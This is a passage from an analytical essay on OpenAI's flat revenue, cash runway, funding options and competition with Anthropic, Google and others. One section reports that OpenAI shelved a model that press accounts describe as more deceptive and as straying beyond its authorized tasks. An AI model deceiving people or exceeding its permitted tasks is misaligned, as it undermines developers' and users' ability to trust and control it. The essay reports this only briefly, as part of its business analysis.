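
In the third quarter, the extra use apparently more than made up for the lower prices, since Bloomberg counted the cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's growth. By October, OpenAI's rivals were offering similar discounts, so customers who wanted to use AI more could do so elsewhere for about the same price. OpenAI would then have had the lower prices without the extra use. This is only an inference from the dates, and it cannot explain much of the stall by itself, because API prices do not affect what subscribers pay. The November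 cuts came too late to affect October's revenue.

### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On September 28, Reuters reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, but its customers got no new version of the large model between September and November 17.

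Any link between the shelved model and the revenue stall is an inference, and the Journal's sources blamed GPT-6.2 for the stall. OpenAI has acknowledged that a separate decision made for safety hurt it competitively. On November 30 it wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its strongest models in September for safety research, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Huxiu. But OpenAI did not quantify that disadvantage or connect it with the flat revenue.

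This explanation fits the timing, because the gap in OpenAI's releases coincided with the best weeks of Opus 5.5, but there are two reasons for caution. The press reported the $70 billion target in October, after OpenAI had shelved the model, so the company presumably still thought it could grow by 40% in the quarter without it. GPT-6.1 Astra also might not have sold well. Users disliked GPT-6.2 Astra partly because it misunderstood what they wanted, and a model that exceeded its instructions could have annoyed them more, or done damage that drove away business customers.

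### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not dispute in its replies to the Journal and Fortune that its revenue was flat. It said it was still at an early stage, its advertising business was growing rapidly and it saw large opportunities in areas such as cybersecurity. It also told Forlini that annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, which was before the stall.

Advertising is the only one of the new businesses with a published revenue figure. At an Axios event on December 3, Friar, the chief financial officer, said that annualized advertising revenue had risen from $2 billion to $3 billion in less than a month. But the $3 billion is extrapolated from a single day, Cyber Monday, which is one of the biggest days of the year for online shopping in the United States. OpenAI must have earned about $8.2 million from advertising that day, compared with about $5.5 million a day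 at the earlier rate. Advertisers pay more when people are shopping for Christmas, so part of the increase will probably disappear in January.

Even at $3 billion, advertising would be only about 6% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, and the shortfall against the November plan was four times that amount. If the total includes advertising, the rest of the business did slightly worse than the total, because advertising was growing while the total stayed flat.

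OpenAI sells its cybersecurity products under a program called Daybreak and is preparing a new family of models for this and other young markets. It has not said how much the program earns. Businesses may well pay high prices for software that finds weaknesses before attackers do, but that revenue would come too late to offset a shortfall in the fourth quarter.

On December 2, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users. If each paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year, almost half of the company's annualized revenue. The true amount depends on how many have cheaper or more expensive plans. At $20 a month, OpenAI would need another 52 million subscribers to make up the $12.5 billion by which it missed its plan.

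Brockman, OpenAI's president, seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. A day after the announcement, he told employees in a memo that the number of users would no longer be OpenAI's most important measure before the IPO. "Time-discounted revenue" will replace it, which means staff should prioritize work that brings in money soon.

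## How long can OpenAI go without an IPO?

OpenAI has enough cash to last until the spring of 2030 if it keeps burning $40 billion a year, the amount it forecasts for 2027. But that forecast assumes revenue will triple. If revenue stayed flat and OpenAI spent as planned, the money would run out in the spring of 2028.

### Loss and cash burn

Press reports use three different measures of how much money OpenAI is losing, and sometimes confuse them.

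| Measure | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Running costs minus revenue, without pay in shares |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | The same, with $2.6 billion of pay in shares |
| Cash burn | $45 billion forecast for 2026, $40 billion for 2027 | Cash going out minus cash coming in from the business |

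*OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), for example, gives the $10.9 billion simply as OpenAI's operating loss. Comparing that with Anthropic's loss of $567 million would make OpenAI look better than it should, because only Anthropic's figure includes pay in shares. Excluding that pay, Anthropic made a profit of 15% of revenue, as Dina noted in November.

OpenAI pays its employees about $10 billion a year in shares. This uses no cash, so it does not shorten the time OpenAI can go without an IPO. If the share price fell, however, employees might ask for higher salaries to make up for the loss. Replacing half of the share pay with cash would add about $5 billion to OpenAI's annual cash burn.

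Even excluding pay in shares, a company's loss can differ greatly from the cash it burns, because it may pay a supplier years before using a service, or use the service first and pay later. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Despite that $21 billion gap, it burned only $8 billion in cash. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 but a positive cash flow of $2.6 billion.

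OpenAI's adjusted loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, but fell from about 150% of revenue to 109%. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion, or almost half, while costs rose by $4.1 billion, or about a quarter. At those rates, revenue would have caught up with costs after about a year. But OpenAI expects revenue of only about $13 billion in the fourth quarter. If costs grow by a quarter again, the adjusted loss will reach a record of about $13 billion, roughly equal to revenue.

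### A forecast that rose by 80%

OpenAI's cash forecast got much worse during 2026. The company expects to burn $45 billion this year, about 80% more than it had forecast earlier, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which cites people familiar with OpenAI's finances. The February forecast was $25 billion, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a summary of the same report. OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves $41.3 billion for the other three, or nearly $14 billion each.

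OpenAI also raised its revenue forecast for the year, but only by about 16%, or $5 billion. It has therefore added about $25 billion to its planned spending, most of it in the second half of the year. 杨 attributes the outflow mainly to computing contracts and hardware. OpenAI is developing its own AI chip, called Jalapeño, and a consumer device.

The burn in the last three quarters is also larger than the adjusted losses seem likely to be, whereas in 2025 it was smaller. OpenAI is probably paying in advance for some computing or equipment that it will count as a cost only later. If so, part of the $45 billion buys something useful for 2027, and the burn overstates how fast the business is losing money, although OpenAI will still have spent the cash.

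### Is the $130 billion really there?

If OpenAI burns $40 billion a year, the $130 billion that a source told Forlini is on its balance sheet would last three and a quarter years. But "on its balance sheet" could include more than cash. According to The Information, OpenAI had over $100 billion in cash at the end of September.

The two figures are compatible. OpenAI received $10 billion from SoftBank on October 1 and $11 billion from other investors on November 6, and at the recent rate it would have burned about $9 billion in October and November. To have $130 billion by December, it must have had about $118 billion in September, which fits "over $100 billion". If it had just over $100 billion in September, it would have about $112 billion now, and the money would last until the autumn of 2029 instead.

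A more serious worry is that the total might include money that investors have promised but not paid. When OpenAI announced its $122 billion round in March, The Information stressed that the money was committed and that much of the cash would arrive later. Amazon put in $15 billion at first. Bloomberg reported at the time that the other $35 billion of Amazon's investment depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

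Amazon paid OpenAI the remaining $35 billion of its investment without either condition being met. It invested $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion in July, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, which summarizes Amazon's quarterly filing. According to 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, people familiar with the deal said Amazon agreed to this only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April, which let Amazon's cloud business serve OpenAI. If Amazon had insisted on its terms, OpenAI would be missing about ten months of burn and would have a strong reason to list at almost any price, because an IPO would release the money. An IPO would now let Amazon sell its shares after a lockup, but it would not bring OpenAI any more of Amazon's money.

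SoftBank has also paid, sending $10 billion on each of April 1, July 1 and October 1, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). Amazon and SoftBank together account for $80 billion of the $122 billion, and Huxiu describes Nvidia's $30 billion as invested. So unpaid promises from the March round can't make up much of the $130 billion. OpenAI still wants up to $9 billion from its current round, which would be additional and would last less than three months.

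### The bills after 2027

The three-and-a-quarter-year runway assumes that OpenAI keeps burning $40 billion a year, which the company does not expect. In a July presentation for a computing deal, it projected a total burn of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Subtracting $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027 leaves $193 billion for the last three years, or about $64 billion a year. At that pace, the money would run out in May 2029. To reach the end of 2030, OpenAI would have to raise another $103 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic raised in November.

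This combines forecasts made at different times. In July, OpenAI may have expected to burn much less in 2026, in which case the overspending since then would come on top of the $278 billion. Or it may have brought forward spending planned for later years, which would leave the total unchanged.

Most of the projected spending is for computing, and OpenAI's figures for it have changed a lot. In November 2025, Altman cited commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Later figures are lower but have been rising again.

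| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Target for computing up to 2030, as told to investors |
| March 31, 2026 | About $665 billion | Purchase commitments, mostly for computing |
| Earlier in 2026 | About $750 billion | Expected cost of computing deals up to 2030 |
| July 2026 | About $856 billion | Computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030 |

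These amounts measure slightly different things. Stan warns that part of the 43% increase between February and July may come from adding infrastructure to the definition. The $665 billion is the firmest, because it comes from OpenAI's financial statements and consists largely of long-term deals to rent data centers and chips. OpenAI can lower a target by announcing a new one, as it did in February, but it would have to renegotiate these contracts or pay to leave them.

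The commitments hardly show in the usual measures of a company's obligations. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* that OpenAI had no debt at the end of March and had spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment that quarter, less than the software company Salesforce. Its partners own the data centers and pay to build them, and OpenAI pays later to use them. This is also how its projected cash burn to 2030 could fall from $305 billion in the May projection to $278 billion in the July one while its planned computing grew.

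OpenAI's largest bills probably come after 2027. Its forecasts of revenue and burn imply total spending of about $80 billion in 2026 and $145 billion in 2027. Even if all of that went to computing, more than $630 billion of the July plan would be left for 2028 to 2030, or $210 billion a year, unless partners cover much of it before then. OpenAI hopes to pay these bills from revenue, which it projected would reach $350 billion in 2030.

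### If revenue does not triple

The forecast for 2027 is already in some doubt. OpenAI plans to take in $105 billion that year and spend $145 billion, a burn of $40 billion. If revenue were 10% lower and spending did not change, the burn would rise by more than a quarter, to $50.5 billion.

In practice, OpenAI's spending would fall somewhat, because it would need less computing to serve fewer customers. How much it could save depends on its contracts. The table shows how long $130 billion would last from the end of 2026, with and without these savings.

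| Assumption | Yearly cash burn | Money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2027 forecast, repeated every year | $40 billion | April 2030 |
| OpenAI's 2027 forecast, then the rest of the July projection | $40 billion, then $64 billion | May 2029 |
| Revenue stays at $50 billion, and OpenAI saves 50 cents for every dollar of missing revenue | $68 billion | December 2028 |
| Revenue stays at $50 billion, and OpenAI spends as planned | $95 billion | May 2028 |

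The last row is deliberately pessimistic, since a company whose revenue had not grown for a year would be unlikely to keep a plan that assumed revenue would triple. But no company can wait until its money is nearly gone to raise more, because investors would know how badly it needed them. If OpenAI wanted to keep a year's burn in reserve, it would have to raise money a year before each date in the table. In the last row, that would be by May 2027, about when it hopes to list anyway.

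### What OpenAI could do instead

OpenAI's main alternative to an IPO has been to sell more shares privately. Its March round raised more than Anthropic's listing and private placement combined, but the current round is far smaller. Investors wired $11 billion on November 6, according to Deutscher. That covers about three months of cash burn at the 2027 rate, and the full $20 billion round would cover about six. OpenAI has given investors more time to join the round, as Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

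The March round may be hard to repeat at any price. Three companies provided $110 billion of it, and SoftBank had to borrow for its share. In September, SoftBank sold $11.1 billion of high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the borrower is riskier, and used the money for OpenAI. This was the largest such sale by any company, according to Newtalk新聞's *軟銀完成對OpenAI的300億美元投資 累計持股達13%* (2026). SoftBank has now put $64.6 billion into OpenAI and owns about 13% of it, so it has a good reason to support the share price, but it may not have much more money to do so.

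Wealthy individuals are a much smaller source of funding. They invested $3 billion in March, according to Engadget's *OpenAI secures another $122 billion in funding* (2026), and that amount would last OpenAI less than a month at its present burn rate. The company has approached them again this autumn but has found little interest so far.

Borrowing would let OpenAI raise money without putting a price on its shares. OpenAI plans to use the debt markets, but it has no credit rating from the major agencies, and the Financial Times reported that this makes borrowing expensive. If it borrowed $40 billion at 10% interest, the loan would cover a year of its forecast burn, but the $4 billion in annual interest would increase that burn by a tenth. OpenAI would also have to repay the loan on a fixed date, and lenders would be paid before all shareholders if the company failed. For a company that expects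 to list within a year or two, a loan could still be cheaper than selling shares at a price it thinks is far too low, but the debt would make things worse if the IPO went badly.

OpenAI has relied most on its suppliers' money, including through two arrangements that didn't require it to sell shares. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build the data centers for a contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data center project in Ohio that OpenAI is renting, according to Huxiu. Nvidia must step in if OpenAI fails to pay, so the project can get financing on better terms than OpenAI could alone.

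When a supplier borrows to build a data center for OpenAI, OpenAI takes on a long series of fixed payments, which it owes whether or not its customers need the computing. Those payments have to cover the supplier's interest as well as its costs, and the supplier will also want a profit. OpenAI also depends on its suppliers' ability to borrow, which has limits. In August, Nvidia and six Wall Street firms announced a plan to finance $500 billion of AI infrastructure, but by November 19 it had not paid out anything. That may only reflect how long such large deals take to arrange, but OpenAI can't count on the money yet.

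OpenAI's last option is to spend less. It has dropped several projects, including a video app, while putting more into Codex, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). These cuts redirected more money than they saved, since the forecast for total spending rose by $25 billion over the year. OpenAI could delay the consumer device or the Jalapeño chip without breaking a computing contract, but delaying the chip might raise costs later, because OpenAI designed it partly to make running its models cheaper.

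Larger savings would have to come from computing, which OpenAI needs both to train new models and to serve customers. Huxiu warns of a vicious circle in which weak growth makes it harder to raise money, and the lack of money then holds back growth. This isn't inevitable, because a company can train fewer experimental models, or serve its free users with cheaper models, and lose little revenue at first. But it's hard to know in advance which experiment would have produced the next successful product.

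### Waiting while rivals spend

All this makes OpenAI much safer than Pejic suggests in describing it as one bad stretch in the stock market away from running out of money. It could wait out a slump lasting all of 2027, even if its own revenue disappointed. Dina reported that two investors told the Financial Times OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment about AI improves quickly. With two or three years of cash, OpenAI can wait longer for that improvement and refuse to list if investors value it at $900 billion in the spring of 2027.

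Refusing is riskier if OpenAI has to outspend its rivals in the meantime. Anthropic's business brought in more cash than it used in the third quarter. If that continues, Anthropic can put the whole $107 billion from its listing into expansion, or about $36 billion a year over three years. If OpenAI increased its planned spending by the same amount, its burn would rise to $76 billion a year and its money would run out in September 2028 instead of April 2030. It would then have to start raising money in 2027 and would have little room to reject a low price.

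But OpenAI may not have to match that increase. It already plans to add about $65 billion of spending in 2027, and extra computing may improve its models only slightly. On its own forecasts, it can pay for 2027 and still have about $90 billion left. Waiting would be harder in 2028, when its cash burn is due to rise. By then, OpenAI will need either the revenue it has promised or a buyer for a large number of shares.

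## Have Anthropic and Google left OpenAI behind?

Anthropic and Google have not yet left OpenAI behind. Anthropic sells far more to businesses than OpenAI does, but ChatGPT still has more users than Gemini or Claude, and OpenAI's newest model ranked above Google's best in November. OpenAI is first or second in most markets. Google's main advantage is money, which may eventually let it leave OpenAI behind.

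### What businesses buy

Pejic's case about businesses rests mostly on Anthropic's 55% share of what companies spend on language models through APIs. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the venture firm's yearly report on business AI spending. OpenAI has 31%, so "close to double" is about right. A year earlier, Anthropic had 40% and OpenAI 27%. The gap has widened, as Pejic says, but OpenAI also gained four points in a very fast-growing market. Google lost the most, falling from 21% to 9%.

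The polling company Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American decision-makers for Menlo between September 8 and 26, according to 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) adds that they control more than $4 billion of AI spending between them. That is about 2% of the $177 billion a year that Menlo estimates businesses spend on AI worldwide. The survey ended 17 days before Google released the first of its Gemini 4 models, so the 9% doesn't reflect how those models have sold.

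The 55% also leaves out some of what businesses buy, such as ChatGPT subscriptions for staff and the AI that Google includes in its office software. Menlo apparently counts the coding tools Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, as applications, separately from API spending.

Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic (Gülen, 2025, *Anthropic leads enterprise LLMs with 32% market share*), and its website now congratulates Anthropic on the IPO. These ties matter more because a survey by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, had different results. The firm found that OpenAI received about 56% of business spending on models (a16z, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*). The 100 executives it polled at large companies expected OpenAI to take 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each (The Decoder, *OpenAI still leads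 enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*).

So each investor's survey put the company it had invested in ahead. The results could differ without either investor having cheated, because Andreessen Horowitz asked about all spending on models, while Menlo reported only API spending. Senior executives may also know more about their company's ChatGPT contract than about its developers' API bills, and the market has moved toward Anthropic since the older survey. Still, the exact percentages in both surveys deserve little trust.

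Payment records are better evidence because they don't depend on memory or guesswork. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and spending software, counts a business as an AI company's customer if it paid that company during the month. Its sample covers more than 85,000 American businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 44.8% of them paid Anthropic in October and 40.6% paid OpenAI. Anthropic's share was up 1.1 points from the previous month, while OpenAI's was flat.

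These two shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI. At least 28.6% must therefore have paid both companies, which is 70% of OpenAI's customers in the sample. These customers can shift spending between the two without signing up a new supplier.

Ramp's data also has a weakness, because it counts customers and misses much of the spending. Businesses on Ramp spent only 0.5% more on Anthropic's tokens in October than in September, while Anthropic's annualized revenue rose by 14%. Most of that growth must have come from customers that Ramp doesn't see, probably very large ones. Kharazian also finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and 1% of a 400-company survey is only four companies. Menlo's sample leans toward larger firms, so its spending is probably less concentrated than that, but a few unusual respondents could still move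 its shares by several percentage points.

A third kind of survey puts OpenAI ahead of Google and Anthropic. In August, the technology news site VentureBeat asked companies which platform they mainly use to build and run AI agents. Of the 162 that named one, 53 chose OpenAI, 39 Google and 18 Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). A company that builds mainly on OpenAI's platform can still spend more on Claude.

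| Source | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Share of API spending | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Kharazian, October 2026 | Share of businesses that paid the company | 44.8% | 40.6% | Not given |
| Marshall, August 2026 | Share naming it as main agent platform | 11% | 33% | 24% |

Anthropic's much larger revenue settles who is ahead in money. But none of these measures puts OpenAI lower than second.

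### Did OpenAI choose the wrong customers?

In its early years, OpenAI put consumers before businesses, which Pejic calls a key mistake. But in August, Friar told investors that OpenAI now makes more from businesses than from consumers, as Forlini noted in October. The company has since said that its annualized business revenue doubled in the third quarter.

The doubling did little to change OpenAI's mix of business and consumer revenue, because consumer revenue grew nearly as fast. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from about $27 billion in the second quarter to about $50 billion by the end of September. If businesses provided half of the revenue at the start and then doubled their spending, they were paying about $27 billion a year by the end, and consumer revenue had risen by roughly 70%. The split between business and consumer revenue also depends on how OpenAI classifies some customers,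 such as small firms whose staff use ordinary subscriptions.

Anthropic's business revenue was then about $57 billion a year, or 80% of its $71 billion total. OpenAI had less than half as much by its own accounting. If it had counted partner sales the way Anthropic does, and if all those sales went to businesses, it would have had about $47 billion. So OpenAI has changed direction, but it is still well behind in business revenue.

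Anthropic's filing shows why businesses are such good customers. Huxiu reports that in the third quarter, employers paid less than $75 a month on average for each employee who used Claude through a company account but didn't use Claude Code. For the top 5% of Claude Code users, they paid about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month per person. An ordinary ChatGPT subscriber pays $20. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic over $1 million in the year to September, and about 250 of them brought over $10 million.

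Most of this spending is on programming. Menlo estimates that businesses spend $34 billion a year on coding tools, and 岳 reports that Claude Code and Codex together receive $24 billion of that, up from about $1 billion a year ago. Among Ramp's customers, engineering teams account for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department, but the amount has fallen since the summer. Customer service's share has grown from 0.8% to 13.3% since June. Kharazian thinks customer service work suits fast, cheap models better than the most powerful ones. If so, the next stage of business demand may favor Anthropic less than the last one did.

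OpenAI is also trying harder to sell to businesses. On November 9 it put its business version of ChatGPT on Amazon's software marketplace, and on December 2 Salesforce agreed to give all its developers and office staff access to that product and Codex. It is too early to see either deal in the revenue figures.

### ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Google reports monthly users for its Gemini app, and that count passed 1 billion in October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). A monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month, so it is always at least as high as a weekly one. ChatGPT's real lead must therefore be larger than the gap between these two figures.

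| Date | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 800 million | 650 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million | 750 million (fourth quarter of 2025) |
| July 2026 | 1 billion | 950 million |
| October 2026 | Not given | More than 1 billion |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | Not given |

Pejic's description of ChatGPT's lead as "shrinking dramatically" was fair until the summer. ChatGPT had 23% more users than Gemini in October 2025 but only 5% more in July. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) reports that OpenAI reached a billion users seven months after its target of the end of 2025, and attributes the slowdown to competition from Google and Anthropic. But ChatGPT then added 200 million users in four months, twice as many as in the previous five. Gemini added about 50 million between July and October. Unless Gemini grew much faster in November,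 ChatGPT's lead has been growing again.

But the evidence on how much people use each chatbot favors Pejic. The measurement company Comscore estimated that ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans typed into seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January to 50% in June. Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%, so the gap shrank from 53 points to 20 in five months. Comscore didn't publish its sample size or margin of error, and its figures stop before ChatGPT's growth picked up. ChatGPT's share could also have fallen without its use falling. If Americans typed 40% more prompts into the seven assistants in June than in January, ChatGPT handled as many as before.

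The number of paying users also looks healthy, having risen roughly 70% since February, from about 59 million to 100 million. Some reports imply that it doubled, but the 50 million usually quoted for February excludes business accounts, while the 100 million that OpenAI announced in December includes them. OpenAI had another 9 million paying business users in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

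Google doesn't say how many people pay for Gemini. Since October 9, it has limited free accounts to its lightest model, and only paying subscribers can use Gemini 4 Argon. Google could afford to offer more for free if it wanted to win ChatGPT's users at any cost. It can also reach people who never open the Gemini app through the AI answers in its search engine, so the app's user count understates its reach.

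Claude is much smaller than ChatGPT. Anthropic reported about 40 million customers in total when it went public, according to Huxiu. It counts customers differently from the way OpenAI counts users, but that is unlikely to explain a thirtyfold gap. Anthropic may be catching up among consumers, as Pejic says, but it is still far behind.

### Who has the best model?

The lead on the Artificial Analysis index changed twice between September and November. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in late October. Google announced Carbon on October 28 but at first gave it only to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders, so most customers could not use it yet. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second.

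An overall index hides differences that matter to buyers. Programmers had reasons to prefer Anthropic, since GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than its predecessor on coding agent tests and users found it frustrating. A company that needs a model for millions of routine tasks will look first at the price. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Sol. The bills may still differ, because one model may need more tokens than the other for the same job.

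Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, which Forlini described as well received and gaining market share. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, told 岳 that the strongest models get the great majority of business spending but that no company's lead is permanent. The past three months support Das on both points. OpenAI had the joint best model in September and the second best in November, so it is hard to argue that it has dropped out of the leading group, and one good release could put it in first place.

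### Does money buy better models?

Pejic's argument about OpenAI's future depends on the claim that cash often buys model quality "linearly". Research on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers train them with more computing power, shows that this is wrong if taken literally.

During training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its "loss" measures how poor its predictions are. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of the computing used:

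loss = k × computing^(−0.05)

Here k is a constant. Ten times as much computing lowers the loss by about 11%. Lowering it by another 11% takes a hundred times the original amount. If the computing for the first model cost $1 billion, the next two would cost $10 billion and $100 billion at the same prices. Later research has found different constants and better ways to use computing, but returns still diminish.

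By this formula, a company with twice its rival's computing power would train a model with only about 3% lower loss. But loss is a poor guide to a model's value, because a small improvement in prediction can be enough for a model to finish a long programming job that the previous one failed to finish. Huxiu reported that Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, published the loss curve of the Claude models on December 4 and proposed that measures of progress also include a model's general abilities.

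A better version of Pejic's claim is that extra money buys a small lead in quality, and that customers pay a great deal for a small lead. This still assumes that the companies spend equally well, and they don't. OpenAI's costs in the third quarter were about $23.5 billion, a third more than Anthropic's $17.6 billion, but Anthropic had the higher-ranked model in November. These totals include the cost of serving customers, which was probably higher for Anthropic because it sold more, and that would leave it with even less for research. Google spent more on data centers and chips than either company's total costs, yet it lagged behind both until October.

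Inside OpenAI, too, research has increased by less than spending. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of AI agent usage a day in October at public API prices, 62% more than in September. In the four weeks to October 18, researchers who run experiments each started 1.68 times as many experiments as in the baseline period last year, a modest gain for such an expensive tool.

A lead in quality also loses its value quickly. The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a result that costs $1 today will cost 28 cents in six months. The average price Ramp's customers paid per token fell 21% in October, a pace of about 17-fold a year, although part of the fall may come from customers switching to cheaper models.

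This can support either side. A leader has to keep spending to stay ahead, which supports Pejic's argument because it favors the company with the most money. But a company that falls six months behind can still sell what was recently the best model in the world at a much lower price, which weakens the argument. Epoch's estimate covers the cost of using models, but training the next leading model may keep getting more expensive. On balance, a shortage of capital would probably force OpenAI to lower its prices well before it lost its customers, and lower prices would still be a serious problem given the size of its losses.

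### What Google can afford

Google's parent Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That is about as much as OpenAI expects to burn in all of 2027. The profit comes mainly from advertising, which ChatGPT has not visibly damaged so far. Revenue from Search and related services rose 12% to $63.4 billion.

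Google also owns every stage of the business. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, so it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. It runs them in its own data centers, trains Gemini there, and distributes the results through Search, Android phones and office software. If Gemini sells badly, Google can rent the same computers to someone else. Its cloud business doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion in the third quarter and tripled its profit to $11.1 billion. 정 (2026) reported in *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락* that TPU sales contributed to the growth and that Alphabet also owns stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX. Alphabet therefore profits when Anthropic succeeds.

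Pejic argues that Google's 9% share of API spending leaves out most of its sales to companies, and a rough calculation supports this. Menlo estimates that businesses spend $122.7 billion a year on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together. Subtracting $57 billion for Anthropic and $27 billion to $47 billion for OpenAI leaves $19 billion to $39 billion for Google, or 15% to 32% of the total. These figures come from different sources, and any error in them changes the result for Google, so the calculation shows only that Google's business sales are probably much larger than its API share suggests.

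Use of Google's models through APIs grew even as Google's share of API spending fell from 21% to 9%. By the third quarter, customers were sending nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through those APIs, more than four times as many as a year earlier. If API spending grew 5.4-fold, as the whole market did, Google's API revenue would still have more than doubled. Revenue could have grown that much more slowly than usage if Google's average price per token fell by about half.

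But Google's money is limited too. Alphabet invested a record $51.4 billion in the third quarter, $9.1 billion more than the cash its business produced, according to Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*. It was the second quarter in a row with such a shortfall. Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of debt that quarter (Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It expects to invest more than $300 billion in 2027, as 凤凰网 reported, or more than $75 billion a quarter. If its business kept producing $42 billion of cash a quarter, as in the third, Alphabet would need about $130 billion from savings or investors over the year.

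Google's shares fell by more than 10% after these results, so investors have begun to ask it some of the questions they ask OpenAI. But Google could cut its investment by a fifth and have cash left over, while OpenAI would need to raise money even if it stopped growing. Pejic's forecast is strongest here, because Google is the company least likely to run out of money in a contest that lasts five years and gets more expensive each year.

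### The companies Pejic sets aside

Pejic dismisses several other developers in two sentences, which seems fair for Meta. Its Llama is the most popular American open-weight model (one that other companies can run and adapt), but it receives only 7% of what American businesses spend on open-weight models. Microsoft is a different case because its Copilot was the most widely adopted AI product among large companies in July, according to Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). But Microsoft relies heavily on other developers' models, so it competes more for customers than to build the best model. The same is true of Amazon, although it released its own open model, Ergo, in early December.

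Chinese developers receive 89% of US business spending on open-weight models, and Moonshot AI's Kimi alone gets 61%. The amounts are small because open-weight models are so cheap, averaging 13 cents per million tokens compared with about 70 cents for closed models. They process 19% of the tokens that American businesses use but receive only 4% of the spending. At those prices, open-weight models are unlikely to overtake OpenAI in revenue, but they limit what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can charge for routine work.

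SpaceX is the most serious omission from this comparison. Its AI division, SpaceXAI, was paid by 6.3% of Ramp's businesses in October, up from 4.1% in September. Kharazian expects a three-way race between SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and credits SpaceXAI with an "immense compute advantage". One month's jump is weak evidence, though, and even if SpaceXAI kept gaining 2.2 points a month, it would need well over a year to reach OpenAI's present share. It also isn't self-sufficient yet. On December 2, OpenAI agreed to supply its GPT-6 models to Grok Build, the coding tool formerly called Cursor that Elon Musk now owns.

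For now there are three leaders, and their order depends on the market. Anthropic leads in sales to businesses but has a small consumer following. OpenAI leads among consumers, with Google second. Google's position among businesses is hard to measure. Pejic's view would become accurate if OpenAI's revenue stayed flat while its rivals' kept growing, but two flat months are too few to conclude that the company with the most users and the second-highest revenue has been left behind.

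## What does the slowdown mean for OpenAI's investors and suppliers?

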